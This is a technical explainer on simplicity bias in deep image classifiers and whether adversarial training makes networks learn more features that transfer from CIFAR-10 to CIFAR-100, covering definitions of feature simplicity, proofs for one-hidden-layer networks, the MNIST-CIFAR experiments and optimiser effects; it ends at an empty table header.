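# Simplicity bias in deep networks, and whether adversarial training broadens the image features they learn

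## What are learned features, transfer and adversarial training?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained neural networks to rely on simple predictive features and neglect more complex ones that predict as well or better. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only colour classifies most photographs correctly but fails on polar bears. Shape would be more reliable, but using it requires a more complicated rule.

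Researchers have often seen simplicity bias as useful because it may explain why very large networks generalise instead of memorising. It becomes a problem when conditions change, or when someone reuses a network on a task where colour does not help. One possible remedy is adversarial training, which engineers developed to protect classifiers against deliberately manipulated inputs. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained this way often do better than standard networks on new datasets, although they are less accurate on the one they were trained on. Researchers still disagree about whether these networks have learned more features or only different ones.

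### From pixels to a representation

An image classifier is a function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class. Training starts from random weights. At each step the training program draws a small batch of labelled images, runs them through the network and computes a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. A cat that the network labels "cat" with probability 0.5 costs 0.69, and one that it labels "cat" with probability 0.99 costs 0.01. The program then computes the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

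$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

This rule is stochastic gradient descent, where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule doesn't specify which properties of the image the network should use to lower the loss. Once the network gives the correct classes probabilities close to 1, the gradient is close to zero, so further training does little to make the network use other properties.

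The network computes its answer in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The last layer is normally linear, meaning that it takes a weighted sum of its inputs for each class. A function called softmax then converts the sums into probabilities. The list of numbers that enters the last layer is the network's representation of the image, written $h$ below. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, $h$ has 2,048 entries.

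Because a linear layer can draw only flat boundaries, training pushes the earlier layers to arrange $h$ so that flat boundaries separate the classes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured this effect in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted a separate linear classifier at each of several depths. The classifiers' error was 99% on the raw pixels and fell almost without interruption to 31% at the last block of layers. The layers put information from the pixels into a form that a linear classifier can use. They may discard some of that information, but they can't add any about the image that the pixels lacked.

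In this literature, "feature" can mean a property of the image that helps to predict the label, such as the colour of the animal. Shah and colleagues use the word this way. To make the features easy to tell apart, they built one dataset by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph, so that each half of the image predicts the label by itself. "Feature" can also mean a quantity that the network computes, such as one entry of $h$ or, more generally, a direction in the representation, which is a weighted sum $w \cdot h$ of the entries. A property of the image can predict the label perfectly even if no direction in $h$ tracks it. A property can also be easy to read from $h$ even if the last layer gives it no weight.

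### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Much of the evidence comes from two small datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton drew from 80 Million Tiny Images. Each dataset has 60,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing. Every image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images.

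CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no classes in common, though some are similar. Krizhevsky notes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that neither "automobile" nor "truck" includes pickup trucks, and CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class, along with bus, streetcar and tractor. It also has relatives of CIFAR-10's cats (leopard, lion and tiger) and dogs (wolf and fox). CIFAR-100 groups its classes into 20 superclasses of five, which give a rough idea of how much the datasets differ. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. In CIFAR-100, nine superclasses are animals, two are vehicles, and the other nine, with 45 classes in all, are things such as flowers, trees, people, furniture and food containers. Training on CIFAR-10 rewards a network for distinguishing cats from dogs, and some of what it learns may help with leopards and wolves, but the training doesn't reward it for distinguishing an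 oak from a maple or a bowl from a cup.

### Linear probes and fine-tuning

Transfer learning means training a network on a source dataset and reusing it on a target dataset. The cheaper way to do it is with a linear probe. The experimenter freezes the network, passes each target image through it to obtain $h$, and trains a new linear classifier,

$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

on the target labels. Only $W$ and $b$ change. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers, since they take a reading without affecting the network. Fitting one is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minimum for the optimiser to get stuck in. In the version that matters most here, which *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses, the network trains on CIFAR-10, the probe trains on the CIFAR-100 training images, and the score is the probe's accuracy on the CIFAR-100 test images. Random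 guessing would score 1%.

Fine-tuning instead continues to train all the weights on the target dataset, and usually gives higher accuracy. In Salman and colleagues' experiments, standard ImageNet networks reached 60.1% on CIFAR-100 with a linear classifier on frozen features and 86.2% with fine-tuning. The extra 26 points come from updating the network's weights on CIFAR-100 images. A fine-tuned score therefore reflects what the network learned from both datasets, while the probe comes closer to measuring only what it learned from the source. The probe can still miss a feature that $h$ contains in a form no linear classifier can read.

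### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose to make a model fail, usually by so little that a person would not notice. In the standard illustration, faint noise added to a photograph of a pig leads a network to classify it as an airliner (lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). Random noise of the same strength rarely has this effect. The adversarial noise works because it changes every pixel in the direction that increases the model's error.

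A linear classifier shows how small changes to many pixel values can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, each between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the values with positive weights by 8/255, about 3% of the range, and lowering the others by the same amount increases the score by 0.96. If each value is instead raised or lowered at random by that amount, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.02.

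A norm measures how small a perturbation is. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a perturbation changes two pixel values by 3 and −4 and no others, its $\ell_\infty$ norm is 4 and its $\ell_2$ norm is 5. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest norm allowed.

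The $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms allow different perturbations. On the 0-to-1 scale, an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 is enough to turn one value from fully dark to fully bright, which an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 does not allow. But the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image at once, and that perturbation has an $\ell_2$ norm of 1.74, which exceeds the $\ell_2$ budget. The change per value that an $\ell_2$ budget allows also depends on the size of the image. Spread evenly, a budget of 3 allows a change of about 14/255 per value in a CIFAR image, but only about 2/255 in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks. Salman and colleagues trained networks with $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5 and $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

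### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the expected loss small over images and labels drawn from the data distribution $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Nothing in this objective concerns the neighbourhood of an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at each image with the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can produce:

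$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximization attacks the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network to withstand the attack. They attacked with projected gradient descent, which takes several small steps that aim to increase the loss and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. For CIFAR-10, they set an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and took seven steps of size 2. One training step then runs as follows.

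1. The program draws a batch of images with their labels and moves each image to a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. It raises by 2 every value whose gradient is positive and lowers by 2 every value whose gradient is negative.
3. It clips any value that has moved more than 8 from the original. In symbols, $x^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
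4. After seven rounds of steps 2 and 3, it computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights as in ordinary training.

For example, a pixel value of 120 may range from 112 to 128. If it starts at 125 and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 127 and then to 129, which the program clips to 128, where it stays. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each in the direction given by the sign of its own gradient. The next time the same image is used in training, the network has changed and the attack starts over.

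The last step needs justification because the worst perturbation itself depends on the weights. Under certain conditions, the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient of the function at the point where the maximum occurs (Danskin's theorem). Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and seven steps find only an approximate maximum, so the evidence that the procedure works is empirical. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around each of several images and found many separate maxima with nearly equal losses, which suggests that one run of the attack is about as good as another. During training, the loss under attack fell steadily. Networks trained against a faster attack with one large step overfitted to it at large budgets and gained no resistance to the multi-step version.

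Adversarial training makes a network more robust but lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered test images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Under a 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network scored 45.8%. *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) measured a standard network's accuracy under the same kind of attack at 0.00%.

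### The conjecture

The idea that adversarial training might cure simplicity bias, and so improve transfer, joins three claims:

1. Training stops at the simple features that predict the source labels.
2. Those features are too few for another dataset.
3. Adversarial training forces the network to learn more of them.

Each needs its own evidence, since any one of them could hold while the others fail.

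To show that networks learn only simple features, an experimenter has to know which features the images contain and be able to disrupt each one separately. Shah and colleagues built datasets that allow this. When a simple and a complex feature each predicted the label perfectly, their networks used only the simple one. The researchers conjecture that the same happens with natural photographs.

Testing whether a network's features are too few for another dataset requires a transfer test. Shafahi and colleagues froze a standard CIFAR-10 network, trained a new last layer on CIFAR-100 and reached 49.7% accuracy, against 78.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-100 from the start. Simplicity bias may not be the cause of this large gap. Even a network that had learned every feature of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the hard ones, might have none that separate CIFAR-100's oaks from its maples.

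The case for expecting adversarial training to add features is geometric. Shah and colleagues point out that a boundary using all the predictive features has a larger margin, meaning it lies further from the nearest example, so crossing it takes a larger perturbation. If two classes lie at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where each coordinate is a feature, a boundary that uses only the first coordinate is at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 from each point, while the diagonal boundary that uses both is at 1.41. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, however, both distances are 1, so even here the incentive to use a second feature depends on the type of attack. Mądry and colleagues add that separating whole neighbourhoods of points can require a far more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves. They found that small networks trained against strong attacks could end up predicting the same class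 for every image. But a more complicated boundary may just use the same features in a more intricate way.

Adversarial training can also work against the conjecture, because a network can lower its loss by ignoring features that a perturbation within the budget can reverse, which leaves it with fewer features. Early results are mixed. The gains that Salman and colleagues report came from networks trained on ImageNet, but when Shafahi and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the source, the robust network's frozen features reached only 41.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, eight points below the standard network's. Adversarial training did not remove simplicity bias at all on the datasets of Shah and colleagues. Better transfer would not settle the question by itself, because a network that has replaced fragile features with sturdier ones may score higher on CIFAR-100 without having learned more features.

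## What counts as a simple feature, and why does training prefer it?

Researchers broadly agree that trained networks favour simple features, but not on what makes a feature simple. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists seven definitions from earlier work and finds no consensus. Paren expects the definitions to agree in most practical cases, since each reflects how much information is needed to describe a function. They can still conflict, which matters because a remedy for simplicity bias has to act on the property that determines which features a network learns.

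### Counting linear pieces

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a piecewise linear decision boundary needs to reach the best possible accuracy using that feature alone. They build their synthetic datasets from three kinds of coordinate, which they call blocks.

In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. One threshold at zero separates them, so the feature needs one piece. A noisy linear block moves a fraction $p$ of the examples into the gap between −0.1 and 0.1, where the value is unrelated to the label. One piece still achieves the best possible accuracy, now $1 - p/2$, or 95% when $p$ is 0.1.

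In a $k$-slab block, the two classes alternate across $k$ separate intervals. A 3-slab might have positive examples near −1 and 1 and negative examples near 0. No single threshold separates these classes, but the V-shaped function $|x| - 0.5$ does, using two linear pieces. In general, separating a $k$-slab takes $k-1$ pieces.

This count gives an exact ranking, but only of features that someone has already isolated. Nobody knows how many pieces it takes to recognise a cat by its shape, and Paren notes that the definition is hard to apply outside toy datasets. Shah and colleagues rank the features in their image data by analogy, treating the handwritten digit as the linear block and the photograph above or below it as the slab.

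### Frequency, projection, description length and degree

"Low frequency" has two meanings in this literature. It can describe a function whose output rises and falls only a few times as the input changes. This meaning fits well with measuring simplicity by counting pieces, since a classifier for a 7-slab has to change sign six times. It can also describe the image itself, where low spatial frequencies are gradual changes of brightness or colour and high ones are fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks learn either from a few low-frequency components or from many high-frequency ones, and likens the low-frequency components to the simple features of Shah and colleagues.

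Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define the bias of a network and leave the simplicity of single features aside. A network $f$ has the bias if its output depends almost entirely on a projection $P$ of the input onto a few dimensions. To test this, they combine two inputs, taking the projected part from $x$ and everything else from $x'$, and check that the output stays the same:

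$$f(Px + P_\perp x') \approx f(x)$$

Ignoring most of the input would be harmless if the ignored part were useless, so the definition also requires that a new model trained only on that part, $P_\perp x$, reaches high accuracy.

Description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes a function. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity, is not computable in general, so applying it to networks requires an approximation.

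The newest of these measures is polynomial degree. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, fit the network's output along the straight line between two data points with a sum $\sum_k c_k T_k$, where $T_k$ is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $k$. The effective degree is $\sum_k |c_k|\,k$, averaged over many pairs of points. On a path from −1 to 1, the function $x$ has effective degree 1. The function $2x^2 - 1$, which is positive at both ends and negative in the middle, as a 3-slab requires, has effective degree 2.

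Effective degree can be estimated for a real network, unlike a count of pieces. Across 27 training configurations of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. Adding a penalty on effective degree raised a small vision transformer's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 87.8% to 90.8%. Simplicity helped in these experiments, but the test images came from the same distribution as the training images. Zhang and colleagues also report that the penalty can fail when simpler features are easier to exploit but less suitable for robust generalisation, which is the situation that matters for transfer.

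### Where the definitions disagree

Measures of simplicity conflict most sharply on parity. For example, the label for a 20-bit input might be whether 10 chosen bits contain an odd or even number of ones. Paren builds datasets from such features because theorists have proved them hard to learn with gradient-based training. Yet the label depends only on the sum of the chosen bits, which is a single direction in the input. The label flips each time that sum increases by one, from 0 to 10, so parity amounts to an 11-slab along that direction.

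| Feature | Input directions needed | Linear pieces along that direction | Lowest polynomial degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear block | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3-slab block | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Parity of 10 bits | 1 | 10 | 10 |

All three features are equally simple when measured by the number of directions. Parity also has a short description. Specifying which 10 of the 20 bits to use takes fewer than 18 bits, since there are 184,756 possible choices, and the program that adds them and checks whether the sum is odd is short. Only the number of pieces and the degree match the difficulty networks have with parity.

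Other pairs of definitions also give conflicting results. Suppose every image of one class contains a faint checkerboard, alternating from pixel to pixel, and every image of the other class contains its negative. This pattern has the highest spatial frequency an image can hold, but a weighted sum of the pixels detects it, so it needs only one linear piece. Effective degree depends on how abruptly the output changes as well as on where the boundary lies. A network that switches suddenly from −1 to 1 at the threshold of a linear block has an effective degree of about 6.4 when the fit goes up to degree 9, although its boundary is as simple as possible.

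Paren describes each feature with two quantities instead of choosing between the definitions. Predictivity is the fraction of examples on which the feature gives the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. This is convenient for experiments, but it can't explain the bias. If a simple feature is one that networks learn easily, then it is nearly a tautology that networks learn simple features first, so an explanation has to start from the training rule.

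### Why gradient descent favours the linear coordinate

Shah and colleagues prove a case in which the whole process can be followed. Each example has a label $y$, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d$ coordinates:

- $x_1 = y$, the linear coordinate.
- $x_2$, the 3-slab coordinate, is 0 when $y = -1$. When $y = 1$ it is 1 or −1 with equal probability.
- $x_3, \dots, x_d$ are random noise from a standard normal distribution.

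Either of the first two coordinates predicts every label. The network has one hidden layer of $k$ units,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j \,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{ij} x_i\Big),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output weights $v_j$ stay fixed at $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$, and training changes only the $w_{ij}$, which start close to zero. The loss is the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - y f(x))$. It is zero for any example whose score has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

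**Each example's contribution.** At the start all scores are near zero, so every example has a positive loss. An example affects unit $j$ only if the unit is on, meaning its weighted sum is positive. If the unit is on and the step size is $\eta$, the example adds $\eta v_j \, y x_i$ to the weight $w_{ij}$ (before averaging over the batch).

The linear coordinate $x_1$ equals $y$, so $y x_1 = 1$ for every example, and all the contributions to the change in $w_{1j}$ have the same sign. Each unit is on for about half of the examples, so $w_{1j}$ changes by about $\eta v_j / 2$ at every step.

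**The slab coordinate.** The product $y x_2$ is 0 for negative examples. For positive examples it is 1 half the time and −1 half the time. These contributions cancel unless the unit is on more often for one group of positive examples than for the other. Writing $a$ and $b$ for $w_{1j}$ and $w_{2j}$ divided by the length of the unit's noise weights, and $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the expected changes are

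$$\Delta w_{1j} = \frac{\eta v_j}{4}\big[2 + \Phi(a+b) + \Phi(a-b) - 2\Phi(a)\big], \qquad \Delta w_{2j} = \frac{\eta v_j}{4}\big[\Phi(a+b) - \Phi(a-b)\big].$$

With 100 coordinates, $b$ typically starts with a magnitude of about 0.1. If $a$ is 0, the linear weight changes by $0.5\,\eta v_j$ and the slab weight by $0.02\,\eta v_j$. When $a$ reaches 3, the unit is on for nearly all positive examples on both sides of the slab. The linear weight still gains $0.5\,\eta v_j$, but the change in the slab weight has fallen to $0.0002\,\eta v_j$.

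As the linear weights grow, $y f(x)$ rises by about $\eta/4$ per step on every example. After roughly $4/\eta$ steps it reaches 1, where the loss and its gradient are zero, so training stops while the slab weights have barely moved. With 100 hidden units and a step size of 0.1, each linear weight grows by 0.005 per step and stops near 0.2 after about 40 steps.

The theorem gives the final sizes, with high probability, as

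$$|w_{1j}| \approx \frac{2}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad |w_{2j}| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{dk}\,\log d}\right).$$

The linear weights are therefore larger by a factor of at least about $\sqrt{d}$, or 100 for 10,000 coordinates. Test error is close to zero, so ordinary accuracy does not reveal that the network has ignored a perfectly predictive feature.

The number of pieces does not appear in this calculation. Training favors the linear feature over the slab because the average of $y x_2$ is zero, so the slab coordinate has no linear correlation with the label. Each single bit in a parity is also uncorrelated with the label. Perturbing the inputs would not obviously change the outcome. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget $\epsilon$ below 1 could reduce each contribution to the linear weight from 1 to $1-\epsilon$, but it would not push the slab weight in a consistent direction.

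### A more general result, with a different margin

Shah and colleagues use very specific data. Morwani and colleagues prove a similar result for any dataset in which the coordinates are independent given the label and only one coordinate separates the classes linearly with a large enough margin. The dataset can have any number of other coordinates. Their network also has one hidden layer, but that layer is infinitely wide, and both the hidden and output layers are trained.

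Morwani and colleagues' main theorem concerns the "rich" regime, in which the hidden weights move far enough from their starting values to learn features from the data. Chizat and Bach had shown that if training converges in this regime, it ends at a maximum-margin classifier. Morwani and colleagues show that, for their data, this classifier behaves like a network of two units that both depend only on the linear coordinate. In the "lazy" regime, where the weights hardly move, they prove for a narrower dataset that the predicted labels depend only on the linear coordinate.

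This is compatible with Shah and colleagues' argument that using every feature enlarges the margin, because the two papers define margin differently. Shah and colleagues mean a distance in input space. In the theorem of Morwani and colleagues, the margin is the smallest value of $y f(x)$ over the training examples, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Putting all the weight on the linear coordinate maximises that value, even though it leaves the boundary closer to the examples. Ordinary training can therefore maximise the margin in the theorem while leaving the input-space margin smaller than it could be.

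Morwani and colleagues also looked for the bias in real images. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on the frozen representation of a pretrained ResNet-50. It was 93.1% accurate on a two-class version of Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet. When they kept one direction of each image's representation and replaced the rest with that of another random image, accuracy fell only to 89.9%. A new network trained without that direction was still highly accurate, so the part the first network had mostly ignored did contain useful features. The result shows simplicity bias in a shallow classifier on top of a deep network, but not how the deep network itself came to use its features.

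### When a harder feature is worth its cost

The theorems describe data in which the simple feature is perfect. Real features usually make mistakes, and then a harder feature has something to offer. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a problem of sending the labels of $N$ images in as few bits as possible. The sender must first describe a model and then correct its errors, so the total cost of a model $p$ is

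$$L(p) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The first term is paid once, and the second grows with the number of images. A harder feature is worth adopting only when the bits it saves on the labels exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. If the easy and hard features cost $L_e$ and $L_h$ bits to describe and leave $c_e$ and $c_h$ bits per label, the switch comes at

$$N^* = \frac{L_h - L_e}{c_e - c_h}.$$

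To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose colour takes 200 bits to describe and gives the right label for 90% of swans and bears, while shape takes 2,000 bits and is right 99% of the time. Encoding each label then takes an average of 0.469 bits using colour and 0.081 bits using shape. Guessing needs no description but takes 1 bit per label.

| Training images | Guessing (bits) | Colour (bits) | Shape (bits) | Cheapest |
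|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 247 | 2,008 | Guessing |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 669 | 2,081 | Colour |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,890 | 2,808 | Shape |

Describing colour shortens the total description once there are about 380 images. Shape overtakes colour at $1{,}800 / 0.388$, or about 4,640 images. If colour were always right, though, shape could not shorten the description further, and no amount of data would bring about the switch. The theorem of Shah and colleagues covers this case. They also found networks that relied only on a noisy linear coordinate with 95% accuracy, even though 7-slab coordinates predicted every label. The compression account can explain this only if there were too few data to offset the longer description of a slab coordinate, or if training compresses poorly.

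To test the account, Marty and colleagues needed a measurable description length. They trained networks on growing amounts of data in which only one feature predicted the label, and added up the extra bits each network needed to encode new labels before it had fully learned the feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network learns it from few examples. Parity would count as complex, even though its ideal description is short.

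The images were handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was above or below 5. Each image also had a colour that partly predicted the label and a small watermark that predicted it better, but a network could use the watermark only after learning many arbitrary patterns. As the training set grew, networks switched from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape and, in a separate set-up, from the digit to the watermark. When the colour was less reliable, the first switch happened with less training data. When there were more watermark patterns, the second switch needed more. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

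This is good evidence that the trade-off is real, at least for small images with features that an experimenter can separate. However, the networks switched from one feature to the next gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch. The theory also relies on the networks' own learning curves to measure how hard each feature is to learn, so it can predict which of two features a network will use but can't explain why one was harder to learn.

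The second switch shows that a more complex feature isn't necessarily a better one. The watermark was more complex than the digit and more predictive in training, but it depended on the environment the images came from, so a network that relied on it could fail elsewhere. When the dataset was limited, the networks continued to rely on the digit.

By the same arithmetic, adversarial training might help when an attack can reverse the colour within its budget, because colour then saves fewer bits per label and the switch to shape takes fewer training examples. If the attack damages shape more than colour, the switch takes more examples.

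### The optimiser changes the order

All of this assumes some form of gradient descent, but many networks now train with other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, which scales the update of each weight separately, on images of handwritten digits with a small coloured patch in the corner that revealed the class. A two-layer network trained with Adam learned more about the digits than one trained with SGD, and was 86% accurate rather than 66.6% when the colour of the patch was reversed at test time.

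Muon, a newer optimiser that DeepSeek has used to train its V4 language model, goes further. It splits the update for a layer's weight matrix into independent directions and gives them all the same strength. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how this affects the order of learning. In networks without nonlinearities, gradient descent learns the directions in the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. A simplified version of Muon learns them all at once and at the same rate, so it finishes learning the weakest first.

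They then trained a convolutional network on images of digits, each with a single bright pixel whose position also gave the label. To see which feature a network relied on, they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied mostly on the digit, while the one trained with Muon picked up the pixel earlier and came to rely on it more. When they made the pixel brighter, the advantage reversed, and Muon did better on digits alone.

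A linear classifier can use the pixel directly, so the pixel is the simpler feature if we count linear pieces. But SGD favoured the digit when the pixel was faint. A feature's strength in the data evidently matters as well as the shape of its boundary, which may explain why SGD did worse than Adam with the coloured patch but better than Muon with the faint pixel.

Learning more features at once didn't always help the networks generalise. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues trained small transformers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The one trained with SGD could also count in steps of −2, which weren't in its training data. The one trained with Muon did poorly on those steps, apparently because it had learned the different steps more separately. These are toy tasks, and the experiments don't show what Muon does at large scale.

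Much of the bias may be present in the architecture before the optimiser begins training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reviews work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues, who estimated which functions a network with random weights is likely to compute, given that it fits the training data. The estimates correlated well with how often SGD found each function.

How much the initial weights affect the trained network depends on the training recipe. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from random weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate and batches of 128, the networks all fitted more than 99.5% of the training images, but their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. Under the same conditions, the range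 was only 4.3 points with Adam and 4.0 with Muon. With a standard, well-tuned SGD recipe, the gap disappeared. The experiment varied only the size of the initial weights, so it does not rule out a bias that the architecture imposes at every size.

### What remains unproved for deep networks

Neither theorem covers a network like those in the CIFAR experiments. Shah and colleagues train only the first of two layers, in a single pass over the data. Their proof also requires the number of coordinates $d$ to satisfy $d \ge \exp\big((8c_n/\eta)^2\big)$, with $c_n$ greater than 14, so even at a step size $\eta$ of 1, $d$ would have to exceed $10^{5000}$. These constants are probably much larger than necessary, because the same bias appears in their experiments with 50 coordinates.

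Morwani and colleagues assume an infinitely wide network. They also have to assume that training converges and that features are independent within each class, which the colour, shape and background of an animal are not. They study only networks with one hidden layer because theorists do not understand the training of deeper networks well enough to repeat the argument for them.

Both theorems require a single coordinate or direction that separates the classes linearly. Photographs rarely have one at the pixel level, where Alain and Bengio's linear classifier failed almost completely. A deep network therefore has to construct simple features before it can prefer them, a step the theorems leave out because they assume the features already exist.

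Theorists have relaxed some of these conditions. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that a small set of prominent neurons can govern a two-layer network even when no linear boundary separates the classes, and raises the possibility that training to a very small loss strengthens the bias. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers deep networks, but its result applies only to the first escape from a saddle point, early in training.

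A proof that deep networks prefer simple functions would not show that the preference is useful. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that classical learning theory proves a link between generalisation and the simplicity of a whole class of models. Recent explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, which has no such proven link to generalisation.

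## How strongly do trained networks rely on simple features?

According to the theorems, a network will rely almost entirely on a simple feature even when a harder one predicts the label equally well. Testing this on larger networks requires measuring how much the output depends on each feature, which ordinary test accuracy does not show.

### Randomised accuracy and AUC

Shah and colleagues measure reliance by breaking the link between one feature and the label. They divide the input coordinates into a set $S$, usually the simplest feature, and the remaining coordinates, $S^c$. To randomise $S$, they replace those coordinates in each test example with the values from another example drawn at random, and keep everything else, including the label. The feature still takes its usual values but no longer predicts the label. The $S$-randomised accuracy is

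$$\Pr\big[f(\bar{x}^{S}, x^{S^c}) = y\big],$$

where $\bar{x}^{S}$ stands for the replacement values. With two equally common classes, a network that relies on $S$ alone drops to 50%. A network that is invariant to $S$, meaning that its output does not depend on it, keeps its original accuracy.

Measuring accuracy after shuffling a feature can fail to show that a network uses that feature a little. Suppose a simple feature $a$ and a harder feature $b$ both equal the label, 1 or −1, and the network's score is $10a + b$. Shuffling $b$ lowers the score of half the positive examples from 11 to 9, which changes no predictions. Shuffling $a$ reduces accuracy to 50%, because $a$ determines the sign of every score. A network that ignored $b$ would have the same two accuracies.

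For this reason the researchers also report a randomised AUC, which depends on how the network ranks the examples. This AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, traced by lowering a threshold from the highest score to the lowest. At each threshold, recall is the share of all positive examples that score above it, and precision is the share of examples above it that are positive. The AUC equals 1 when every positive example outranks every negative one, and about 0.5 when the ranking is random and the classes are balanced.

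In the example, shuffling $a$ leaves positive examples with scores of 11 or −9 and negative examples with scores of 9 or −11. The positives still tend to score slightly higher, so the AUC is about 0.8. An AUC near 0.5 would therefore make even a weak use of $b$ unlikely. Shah and colleagues also compare the full distribution of scores before and after shuffling, which would reveal the change from 11 to 9.

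### Networks that ignore half of the image

Each image in the MNIST-CIFAR dataset consists of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, above a photograph from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class shows a zero above an automobile, and every image in the other shows a one above a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four convolutional networks (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on 50,000 of these images.

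All four networks classified the test images almost perfectly. When the researchers shuffled the photographs, the AUC stayed at 1.0 and the scores hardly changed. When they shuffled the digits, the AUC fell to about 0.5. A network given a zero above a truck was as confident in its answer as when given a zero above an automobile. The result was the same with the digits one and four, and with airplanes and ships in place of automobiles and trucks.

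The photographs were informative enough for a GoogLeNet trained only on the CIFAR half to reach 95.4% accuracy. The digits allow slightly higher accuracy, so simplicity is not the only possible reason the networks relied on them. The synthetic datasets remove this difference because every coordinate predicts the label perfectly. Each dataset has 50 coordinates, and the researchers apply a random rotation so that the network does not receive the features as separate inputs.

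| Training data | Simplest feature | AUC after shuffling the simplest feature | AUC after shuffling all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
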